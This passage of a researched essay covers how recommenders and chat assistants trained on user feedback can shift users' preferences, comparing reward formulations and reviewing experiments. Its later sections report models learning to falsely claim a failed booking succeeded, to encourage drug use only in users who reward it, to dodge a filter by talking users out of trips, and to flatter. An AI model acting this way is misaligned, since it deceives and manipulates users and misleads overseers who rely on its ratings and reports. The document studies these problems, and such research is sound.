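No platform appears to have announced using a penalty of this kind, and no public study appears to have tested one on real users. Facebook's trial of ranking borderline nudity lower, described earlier, penalized a type of content rather than a change in the user.

One of the closest follow-ups is *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, three of whose six authors worked at Meta. Its recommender never shows harmful content, but a user who rejects the whole slate may find some elsewhere. The objective is

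probability of a click − λ × probability of harm

where λ sets how much harm counts. Suppose a user clicks on something in the slate 60% of the time, and 10% of what she finds on her own is harmful. The probability of harm is then 0.4 × 0.1, or 4%. A slate that she clicks on 70% of the time lowers it to 3%. The more clickable slate is better on both counts, so the recommender shows the same items whether λ is zero or enormous.

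This holds only if her tastes are fixed. If clicking on a fairly violent film gives her a taste for more violent ones, the most clickable slate may increase the harm from films she later finds by herself. A designer who adds a penalty but treats users as unchanging may therefore end up with an ordinary engagement maximizer. The result supports Carroll's decision to model how preferences change before penalizing anything.

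The paper also proves that a common optimization method can give arbitrarily poor results once tastes change, and proposes a different one. In a test that started from real film ratings and used parental guidelines to label harmful films, the new policies did up to 77% better than the alternatives. But the users' reactions to the recommendations were simulated.

Research on real logs has mostly had other aims. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) detects changes in people's tastes, for example in books, so that a recommender can keep up. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) examines whether Amazon's book recommender has made it harder over time for people to change their preferences. It measures this from outside, with a biased fraction of the data that the real system uses, and doesn't train a recommender to behave differently.

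*Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* (2024) cites Carroll and colleagues but has nearly the opposite goal, which is to guide users' preferences deliberately. A model that predicts how recommendations change people could serve either purpose. A company that built one to penalize preference shifts could use it to produce them by changing the sign of a term in the objective.

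Users may also limit the change themselves. In the mathematical model of *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user who always clicks can drift a long way from her original opinion, while one who gradually uses the service less returns to it. A user can also adjust how often she clicks to keep the drift within a limit she has chosen. If real people do this, it creates a problem for Carroll's method, because someone who skips council clips to avoid becoming absorbed in politics would leave the same log as someone who finds them dull. A network trained on that log would probably infer that she doesn't like them.

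### Feeds without profiling as a baseline

European law may offer a better baseline than random recommendations. According to the European Parliament's summary of the Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines must offer users recommendations that do not rely on profiling, the automated analysis of personal data such as past clicks. This duty is in Article 38, and platforms began to introduce such options in 2023.

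Real people use these feeds, so researchers could observe how their tastes develop instead of simulating it. But the feeds differ greatly between platforms. *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), which the European digital rights network EDRi submitted to the Belgian regulator, notes that some platforms offer a chronological feed of the accounts a user follows. On YouTube, by EDRi's account, users instead have to turn off their watch history, which takes at least five steps on the website and seven in the Android app. None of the steps mentions a feed without profiling. The home page then goes blank except for a prompt to turn the history back on, although recommendations still appear beside each video.

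This account comes from an advocacy group that accuses the company of breaking the law. If it is accurate, YouTube's home page comes close to having no recommender, unlike a chronological feed, which is a recommender with a different rule. EDRi suggests that YouTube could fill the page with the videos other users watch most, but that would make a poor baseline because a video's popularity depends partly on how often profiled feeds have recommended it.

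A chronological feed also shows posts from accounts that a user followed because of an earlier ranked feed, as in Gauthier's experiment on X. The most useful baseline would come from new users, before a ranked feed has influenced whom they follow.

People who look for these settings probably differ from those who don't, so researchers would need to assign the feeds at random. Users would also have to stay on their assigned feed for months, which some apps have made difficult. Facebook and Instagram used to return people to the profiled feed whenever they closed the app or website. In October 2025 a Dutch court ruled that this was a prohibited "dark pattern", a design that steers people away from a free choice. The court ordered Meta to provide a simple way to opt out and to keep each user's choice in effect, according to TRT World's *Dutch court orders Meta to let users opt out of algorithmic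 timelines*.

In March 2026, a Dutch appeals court upheld a ruling that requires Meta to offer chronological feeds (CNA, *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*). The ruling covers only users in the Netherlands, and Meta said it would challenge it in full proceedings. Bits of Freedom, the digital rights group that brought the case, wrote in August in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) that it had spent recent months checking whether Meta was following the court's orders.

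Privacy law may be a bigger obstacle. Carroll's method needs a record of what each person saw and chose. The EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, says in its factsheet *GDPR and DSA how they interact* (2025) that a platform should not keep collecting personal data to profile a user for future recommendations while that user has the option without profiling turned on. Meta objected to the draft guidelines behind the factsheet, arguing that neither the Digital Services Act nor the EU's general privacy law contains such a ban.

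The factsheet's wording concerns profiling for future recommendations, so even if the ban stands, a separate study with consenting volunteers might be possible. Researchers could randomly assign new users to a profiled or an unprofiled feed and, some months later, show everyone the same slates, as in Google's experiments on ads. They could then compare the two groups' average choices without building a profile of anyone.

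The difference between the groups would measure the overall effect of profiling on what people choose, including any benefit from introducing them to things they come to love, but not how tastes develop without any influence. Carroll's framework allows more than one safe shift, though, so a company could add the unprofiled feed to its list of safe shifts without treating it as natural. The company could also check its learned model by having it predict the unprofiled group's choices before the results came in.

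## Which of a user's changing preferences should count

Preventing harmful changes in preference requires deciding which changes are harmful. Suppose Ruth found council politics dull in March, and by June, after three months on her app, she never misses a meeting. The June feed is a waste of her evenings by her March tastes but excellent by her June tastes. Carroll's penalty gave equal weight to three sets of preferences, but he and his colleagues offered that as a hedge between imperfect standards.

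*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which Carroll wrote with Russell and three others at Berkeley, compares eight standards for deciding which preferences should count and finds that each fails in at least one case.

### A model in which the judge can change

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a single reward function that stays the same whatever the system does. The paper instead uses a dynamic reward Markov decision process, which adds the person's cognitive state, θ. This state includes anything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, such as her beliefs and moods, so it is broader than the list of tastes in Carroll's earlier work.

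Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which is the score a person in that state gives to action a when it turns situation s into s′. The transition function gives the joint probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state, because an action can change both the situation and the person's cognitive state.

In the paper's main example, a system can either push conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. One push makes him a believer. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his original views. The two versions of Bob give these scores:

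| Action | Original Bob | Believer Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Push | −100 | 100 |

(The scores for doing nothing come from an example in the appendix that the paper describes as mathematically identical.)

Each version of Bob also judges what happens when he is the other version. The original Bob does not want to be shown conspiracy theories even if he becomes a believer, and scores H steps of pushing them at −100H, while the believer scores the same steps at 100H. The paper calls such a situation normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

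### Judging each step by the person at that step

Real-time reward scores each action by the person's cognitive state when the action happens:

R_θ₀(first step) + R_θ₁(second step) + R_θ₂(third step) + …

The argument for judging each moment by the preferences the user has at that moment is that she is the person it affects. A long-horizon recommender rewarded for engagement optimizes roughly for this, since each click reflects the user's preferences when she clicks.

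If the system pushes at every step, the original Bob scores the first push at −100 and the believer scores each later one at 100. Over H steps the total is

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

Doing nothing for H steps earns 10H. With two steps, pushing earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. With three, pushing earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30, so the best policy is to convert Bob immediately and keep him converted, which is a simple case of user tampering.

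A defender of real-time reward could accept this result. If the scores are right, Bob's later satisfaction outweighs his first objection. But adding the scores assumes that a point from the original Bob is worth the same as a point from the believer, and the paper gives a second example that makes this hard to accept:

| Action | Original self | Changed self |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 25 |
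| Influence | 0 | 20 |

Both selves prefer that the system do nothing, by 5 points. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50. Influencing the person for nine steps and doing nothing on the last earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The system therefore influences the person against the wishes of both selves, only because the changed self gives everything a higher score. In a recommender, the changed self might be someone who clicks more on whatever she sees.

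The original Bob can't solve the problem by scoring the first push at −1,000, because if he is allowed to adjust his scores to get his way, the believer must be allowed to as well. According to the paper, neither would then have a reason to stop adjusting them.

Final reward scores the whole history by the person's cognitive state at the end, on the theory that people understand their lives better in hindsight. It gives the system an even stronger incentive to influence people. After a single push, Bob scores that push at 100 and his original objection isn't counted, so the system gets a higher score by converting him even if it acts only once.

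Myopic reward counts only the current step, scored by the user's current preferences. A recommender with this reward doesn't push the original Bob, because the first push would lose 100 points, but it keeps pushing him if he is already a believer. It also loses the benefits of planning ahead.

### Judging by the person at the start

Initial reward scores every step by the cognitive state the person had at the beginning. This seems to remove the incentive to change anyone, because later opinions don't affect the total. If the system first encounters Bob in his original state, it does not change him.

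However, if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when he starts using the system, it promotes them forever. If he loses his belief, the system works to restore it, although he now objects. The paper calls this reward lock-in. Its other example is a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those habits after he might have begun to question them.

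Everitt's frozen preference model is close to initial reward if engineers never refresh it. Refreshing it doesn't necessarily help, because if they ask Bob what he wants while the system is keeping him a believer in conspiracy theories, he will ask for more of them.

Initial reward can also give a system reason to change someone. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In its version, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An assistant could motivate him, but once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and scores each further step at −10. An assistant that maximizes reward under his initial preferences should still push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

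In another example from the appendix, a man drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. A system can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. His initial self would be fully satisfied with two units, but his changed self scores them at −5 because he is worried and still misses his target.

So initial reward can lead a system to lock in people's initial preferences, or to change people in pursuit of a goal they no longer have when they reach it. Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by using the preferences a person would have developed without the system. But it can't support improvements that wouldn't have happened without the system, and it doesn't solve the problem in Derek's case. He would still want to be a poet without the assistant's influence, so the assistant still pushes him.

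### Forbidding influence or consulting every self

Constrained real-time reward adds up the same scores as real-time reward, but allows only policies under which the person's cognitive states develop with the same probabilities as they would without the system, which excludes influence by construction. It tends to favour inaction too much, and in most of the paper's examples the best permitted policy is to do nothing.

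It isn't clear what doing nothing would mean for a recommender. In an example about clickbait, one paper defines it as showing the news that a site ranking posts by upvotes would display, and describes this choice as somewhat arbitrary.

Under privileged reward, designers choose one of the user's cognitive states and score everything by its preferences. This works well if they choose Bob's original state, but badly if they choose Derek's ambitious one. Their choice also determines whether the method errs towards influence or inaction.

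The last objective, ParetoUD, uses the preferences of every self the person could become. It counts a policy as unambiguously desirable if all of these selves rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. It then selects one of these policies that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other would be better for one self without being worse for another. In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide whether to be a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career. For Bob, only doing nothing qualifies. ParetoUD errs towards inaction whenever a person's possible selves disagree strongly.

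The appendix adds a case that is harder on all eight. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100. Energized Diana scores it at 100 and wants nudges even for the times when she is tired. Her scores and the effects of each action are the same as Bob's. These are the best policies for people who start as the original Bob, the tired Diana and the ambitious Derek:

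| Objective | Bob | Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Push | Nudge | Leave alone |
| Final | Push | Nudge | Push until the last step |
| Initial | Leave alone | Leave alone | Push |
| Natural shifts | Leave alone | Leave alone | Push |
| Constrained real-time | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic | Leave alone | Leave alone | Push |
| Privileged | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self |
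| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. No general rule based on the scores can do both, because the scores are identical. Designers could get both results by giving priority to the preferences of the original Bob and the energized Diana, but they would have to make each such decision by hand, and a feed that covers thousands of subjects would need a great many. Even Diana's case is disputable, since she may be right not to want a machine bothering her.

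One reply is that the model leaves out what distinguishes the two cases, such as the fact that the conspiracy theories are false. According to the paper, a fuller description might separate them, but designers probably couldn't collect everything relevant from users and express it as rewards. The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail on a real platform, where many changes in taste may draw no objection before or after they happen.

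### How the horizon affects influence

Myopic training is one remedy for user tampering, but *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* argues that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people. Under its definition, such an incentive exists whenever every best policy makes a person's cognitive state develop differently than it would have without the system. This broad definition includes accidental side effects, unlike the definition of an instrumental control incentive.

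A longer horizon allows influence that takes several steps. It also gives influence that lowers reward at first enough time to make up the loss, as in Bob's case. The paper proves a general version of this for a person who has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after switching to the second. If some policy gets more reward per step in the long run after the change than any policy gets without it, then under real-time reward the change is always worthwhile when the horizon is long enough.

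But a longer horizon can also reveal harms that arrive late. Clickbait gets a click now and makes the user distrust later recommendations. A system that looks only one step ahead doesn't account for that distrust and shows the clickbait, which a longer horizon may prevent. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, according to the paper. A longer horizon could also make it worthwhile for the system to build an addictive habit, because it counts rewards that come too late for a myopic system.

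The incentive to influence users can appear and disappear as the horizon grows. In one constructed example, influence becomes possible at two steps, but the incentive exists only at horizons from six to 15 steps and is gone at 16. In another, it exists at every odd horizon and at no even one. These examples are artificial, but they mean that finding no incentive at one horizon is weak evidence that there is none at another.

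### Changes a person can endorse

Philosophers have proposed judging a preference change by whether the person endorses it, and their proposals differ mainly in when the person is asked. Asking beforehand respects the aims she has before the change. In one paper's opening example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the assistant obeys her later request for fast food, her original request served no purpose.

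Prior endorsement fails for Derek, who would agree to become a poet and then regret it. It also rules out some good changes, because people often can't appreciate an interest before they have it. In March, Ruth might have refused an offer to make her care about council meetings. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that people can't make a decision that transforms them fully rationally, because it also changes the basis on which they would judge it.

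L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that she is better off. This allows for acquired tastes, and Ruth in June would approve of hers. But the believer Bob would approve too. Manipulation that works well enough makes its target approve of it, which is the weakness of final reward.

Richard Pettigrew suggested requiring a person's agreement both before and after their preferences change. This blocks Bob's conversion and Derek's unhappy career. ParetoUD extends the idea to long sequences of actions and to every self the person could become, but it also blocks the trainer from nudging Diana. Pettigrew's own version is less strict because it relies on a person's overall view, which may already give some weight to their past and future selves. In other work, he proposed averaging the values of different selves. Carroll and his co-authors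 find this promising, but they object that even reasonable weights could lead to inconsistent plans if people reconsider them at every decision.

Another option is to count the preferences a person would endorse on reflection. The economist David George appeals to second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning may want another video and also want not to want it. Her second-order preference gives grounds for criticizing the habit without an outsider deciding what is good for her. This standard works only if second-order preferences don't change along with first-order ones. They can change together, as when someone who becomes a believer is also glad to believe.

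Ideal observer theories avoid this by relying on what someone would want if she were fully informed, impartial and calm. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition similarly relies on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. A well-informed Bob would presumably reject the conspiracy theories even if the actual Bob had come to love them. But nobody can put a user into such a state, so a company would have to guess what her ideal self would want, which in practice amounts to privileged reward with the company choosing which self to privilege.

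### Ranking by what users say they want

A more practical proposal is to ask users directly. Smitha Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested what difference this would make in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (final version 2025), an audit of Twitter's engagement-ranked and chronological timelines. In February 2023 they collected the top ten tweets from each timeline for 806 users, mixed them together and asked the users, about each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

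Users rated the tweets chosen by the engagement algorithm slightly higher overall than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the timeline's political tweets. In Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the platform. Time spent was therefore a poor guide to what people said they wanted, at least for politics.

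The researchers then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each answer 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and kept each user's ten highest-scoring tweets out of roughly 20, breaking ties at random. These tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than those in the engagement timeline, and they were less partisan and less hostile.

Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility dropped mostly because the timeline had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the two timelines. So people who got what they asked for would see fewer attacks on their own side, but also less from people who disagree with them.

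A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The researchers achieved this by adding their own judgement that hostility is bad to the users' answers. The pool of tweets was also very small, and the engagement algorithm had chosen about half of it. Users might welcome civil tweets from opponents if the pool contained more of them.

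In autumn 2024, Epstein and colleagues measured how participants ranked 19 broad values, such as tradition and caring for others, and which of these values X's feed favoured. Posts from the accounts participants followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to go against their values, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican correlation was slightly positive.

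Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, but replies did not. According to the published account of its algorithm, X may weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people argue with posts they object to and then receive more of them. They have not tested this causally, and their data on participants' own engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people. If they are right, some of the gap between people's feeds and their stated values comes from which behaviour a company chooses to count, and the company could narrow it without asking users what they value.

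Companies already use some survey answers. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports on a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms. They agreed that many platforms predict users' answers to questions about individual posts and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can improve retention. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than answers, because people may not act as they say, or may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Answers are also much scarcer than clicks, so they are harder to predict.

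Surveys can correct for impulses, since the user who regrets her late nights could say so, but they don't determine which version of a user should count. Bob's scores of −100 and 100 could themselves be survey answers. A system that asks for a rating after every item and maximizes the sum is optimizing real-time reward, with ratings in place of clicks, and gains by making people easier to please. Asking only when someone joins gives initial reward, with its lock-in. A single question at the end of the year about the whole year gives final reward.

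Stated preferences can shift even without any such incentive. In Adomavicius's laboratory study, people's ratings moved towards the rating a recommender had shown them. The ranked feed may also have influenced whom people followed in the Twitter audit, as in Gauthier's experiment on X, and so what their chronological timelines contained. The audit collected all its answers within about two weeks, after an unknown amount of earlier exposure to the feed, so it can't show what people would have wanted without that exposure.

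An experiment that ends by showing two groups the same slates could also measure this shift if the users rated the posts. The platform would still have to choose whose ratings to train on.

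## What recommenders show about other systems trained on human feedback

Companies have started to train chat assistants on their users' reactions, much as they train recommenders on clicks. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot on heart-emoji reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they say the long use of clicks and likes in recommendation inspired their method. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) expect similar commercial incentives to shape how companies train language models.

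If they are right, recommenders may be an early case of a more general problem. The argument for treating them as a precedent has four premises:

- The system acts on the people who judge it.
- Its actions can move their judgments.
- Training reinforces whatever moves those judgments in the system's favour.
- The feedback record does not show that this happened.

If all four hold, developers would see approval rise without knowing whether the system had improved or its judges' preferences had changed. The argument could also apply to chat assistants trained on user ratings and to AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a flight and submit the result to a person for approval.

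| | Recommender | Chat assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person judges | Items on a slate | A reply | Finished work, or a report on it |
| Feedback | Clicks, viewing time | Ratings, emoji reactions, continuing to chat | Approval or rejection |
| A way to move the judgment | Content that changes tastes | Flattery, argument, omission | Hiding a failed step |
| What the feedback leaves out | Whether tastes changed | Whether the user's views changed | Whether the work matches the report |

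Recommenders always act on the people whose feedback trains them. Whether an assistant does depends on who gives the feedback. A user may talk to the same assistant for months, but a paid annotator reads a reply, scores it and moves on, so the system has little chance to change the annotator's preferences.

A system trained on human feedback might satisfy a user's existing preferences or change them. Suppose Ruth asks an assistant about a letter she has written to the council, hoping to hear that it is good. If the assistant praises the letter and she gives it a thumbs-up, it has satisfied a wish she already had. If months of praise convince her that her writing needs no criticism, and she starts to mark down candid replies, the assistant has changed how she judges its replies. The log contains a thumbs-up in both cases, but only the second resembles user tampering, and only if training favoured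 the praise because of its later effect on her ratings.

### Whether assistants can move people's judgments

The strongest evidence that assistants can change minds comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere. In the study, 6,923 people held text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, and 8.2 points further than members of the public.

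Their advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters.

The experiments show that models can persuade people when researchers instruct them to, but not that training on ratings would lead a model to do so. The opinions were also about policy rather than the quality of the assistant's work.

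Whether people felt that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Ratings from these people would therefore have done little to discourage false claims.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect, a question that matters more for an assistant that people use every day.

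*Sycophancy* is the usual name for an assistant's tendency to flatter and agree. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured how it affects people's judgment of a conflict and their opinion of the assistant. In one analysis, sycophantic replies raised people's belief that they were in the right by 2.1 points and lowered their stated likelihood of repairing the situation by 1.4 points. People also rated these replies higher for quality and trust, and said they were more likely to return to the assistant.

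People gave higher ratings to the replies that changed their beliefs. This doesn't establish that the change in belief caused the higher ratings, because people may just enjoy being agreed with.

Changing a user can also be the purpose of the service. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people had one session with a chatbot designed to help them rethink their beliefs about a breakup. Asked whether they would recommend it, they gave it 7.9 out of 10, while a control group that only answered surveys gave their app 5.8. A week later, 56% of respondents in the chatbot group reported a moment of insight, compared with 23% of controls.

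Evidence about repeated use is more limited. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reviews a four-week study of 981 people. Those who spent longer talking to ChatGPT reported more loneliness and emotional dependence and less contact with other people. The associations were small and could arise because lonelier people talk to chatbots more. The paper also reviews an earlier three-week study in which people's attraction to a chatbot declined over seven short conversations. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) followed users of an exercise-coaching chatbot and found no clear change in how useful they thought it was.

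None of these findings isolates a change in how people judge replies. An experiment like Google's on ads could do so by randomly assigning people to a flattering or a candid assistant and later having both groups rate the same replies.

Users can also resist. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed the flattery and stopped using the assistant for anything but practical tasks. If they also stop rating conversations, the remaining ratings come from users who mind flattery less. Average approval could then rise through covariate shift, even if no user's preferences changed.

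### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what a language model learns when some of its users reward harmful replies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely, and repeated three steps:

1. The model talks to simulated users.
2. Another language model, playing the user, rates the conversation.
3. Training makes the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely.

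The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, works with separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it doesn't need people to compare two replies to the same question. The users appeared in four settings:

| Setting | What the user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket, where the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
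| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | A good experience after doing it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy and political settings, the model mostly pleases users by supporting wishes and opinions they already have. Falsely reporting that a booking succeeded changes what the user believes, but the user still wants the same ticket. The advice setting is closer to user tampering, because the model gets better ratings later by changing what the user decides to do. Talking someone out of a trip is similar, since a user who no longer wants the ticket won't mind that the booking failed. But Williams and colleagues designed the advice setting so that the user's decision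 leads to a good experience, and they call that design unrealistic.

It's also unrealistic that everyone would reward encouragement to take drugs, so in a further experiment only some of the therapy users did, and the others preferred sound advice. Even when just 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them to take drugs. The descriptions implied that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without that hint.

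Training on human feedback favours a model that can tell users apart and give each what they reward. Suppose 98 of 100 users reward honest advice and two reward encouragement. A model that is honest with everyone gets 98 points, one that encourages everyone gets two, and one that adapts to each user gets all 100.

The remedies worked only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training, up to three quarters of the total, but the model remained nearly as harmful in the therapy setting. It did score better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the remedy could make a harmful model look safe. Even without the safety data, these tests often showed no difference between the harmful model and the original, and they showed none when only 2% of users were affected.

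They also tried to prevent deception by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting it led the model to switch from lying about the ticket to influencing what the user wanted by discouraging the trip, which was harder for the filter to detect.

These results don't depend on long-term planning. Most conversations lasted one or two turns, and when the researchers tried to optimize over as many as ten turns, training became unstable and the models were not significantly more harmful. The main limitation is that language models played the users, following the researchers' instructions. The experiments therefore show how training on such feedback affects models, but not how many real people would give it.

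### When the model cannot tell users apart

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which the model couldn't see which users wanted validation. The researchers trained a model to give emotional support to simulated users and rewarded it based on the user's emotional state at the end of the conversation. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of these users from none to half. They then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers had asked whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged half of the writers to be at fault.

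The original model told 34% of the at-fault authors that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. Training with no validation-seeking users left this figure unchanged, and each ten-point increase in their share raised it by three to four percentage points.

The model still distinguished people at fault from people who weren't as well as before, but it endorsed both groups more often. Asking for honesty made little difference. The endorsement rate rose 11 points for at-fault authors who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, compared with 13 points for those who made no request.

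Endorsing everyone can pay even if most people don't want it. If a share p of users gain a from an endorsement and the rest lose b, it raises average reward when

p × a > (1 − p) × b

In the training set that Zhang and colleagues started with, 24.6% of users wanted validation. Endorsement then has a net benefit if each of the other users loses less than about a third of what each user who wanted validation gains. The model also rarely challenged users during training, so it had little chance to learn that some would have preferred being challenged.

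When the researchers told the model each user's goal during training, it mostly behaved like Williams's model. It endorsed at least 96% of the users who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter than the original model with at-fault users who had other goals.

Williams and colleagues argue that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will score it, so it can learn only what works on average. Zhang's result suggests that learning what works on average prevents a model from targeting individuals but can spread a milder form of the problem to everyone. However, Zhang used simulated users and one main model, and measured changes in the model, not in people.

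### Training on real users' reactions

Experiments with real users confirm that training reinforces behaviour that nobody requested. Han and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores replies during training, to predict whether a user would react to a reply with a heart. They then trained three versions of Meta's assistant for helpfulness and safety, giving the heart prediction a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

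Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of the original assistant's messages. The middle version got 9.7% more hearts. The most heavily weighted version got 28% more, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also said goodbye too soon and sometimes repeated its farewell at every turn. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%.

Users already tended to send a heart as they ended a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The reward model learned this association, and training produced more farewells. This could happen without the assistant changing its users, and the test didn't measure whether it had.

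In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe the loop at Meta more fully. They produced 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and repeatedly refitted the reward models as new data came in. They compared each of the eight publicly released versions with the one already in use in seven-day live tests. Seven of them raised engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of its depth. As with Krueger's outer loop, a version could have done better in these tests by changing users during the week, even though no single reply got credit for the change.

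The developers took their main training signal from trained annotators. They found predictions of thumbs-up reactions unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning, partly because people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They used these predictions only to help rank candidate replies. The reward model also had limits, since version 12 beat its predecessor more than 70% of the time by the reward model's scores, but real engagement fell.

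The reward models also predicted newer preferences poorly. One chose the preferred reply 73% of the time on data from the period it was trained on, but only 56–58% of the time on later batches. This is distributional shift, but it isn't good evidence that users' tastes had changed, because trained annotators supplied the preferences, and the assistant and its conversations were different by then.

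### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure involving user ratings was an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

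The update made several changes, including adding a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

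This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Ratings therefore probably contributed, but OpenAI's account doesn't show how much.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the positive user data. This supports the premise about the feedback record, because approval rose while OpenAI itself judged a few days later that the model had got worse.

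In this episode, users already liked being agreed with, and training made the assistant agree with them more. Some users may have become angrier or surer of themselves, but OpenAI did not report measuring this. Its account does not suggest that the model learned to flatter users because flattery would make them easier to please later.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. As with recommenders, optimizing for longer-term satisfaction could discourage harms that users notice late, but it could also reward making users easier to satisfy.

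### Agents whose work a person approves

An agent can win approval by doing the job or by making it look done. The booking assistant learned to make a booking look done when it wasn't, because the user could see its messages but not the failed call to the booking tool. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead real annotators on factual and coding questions.

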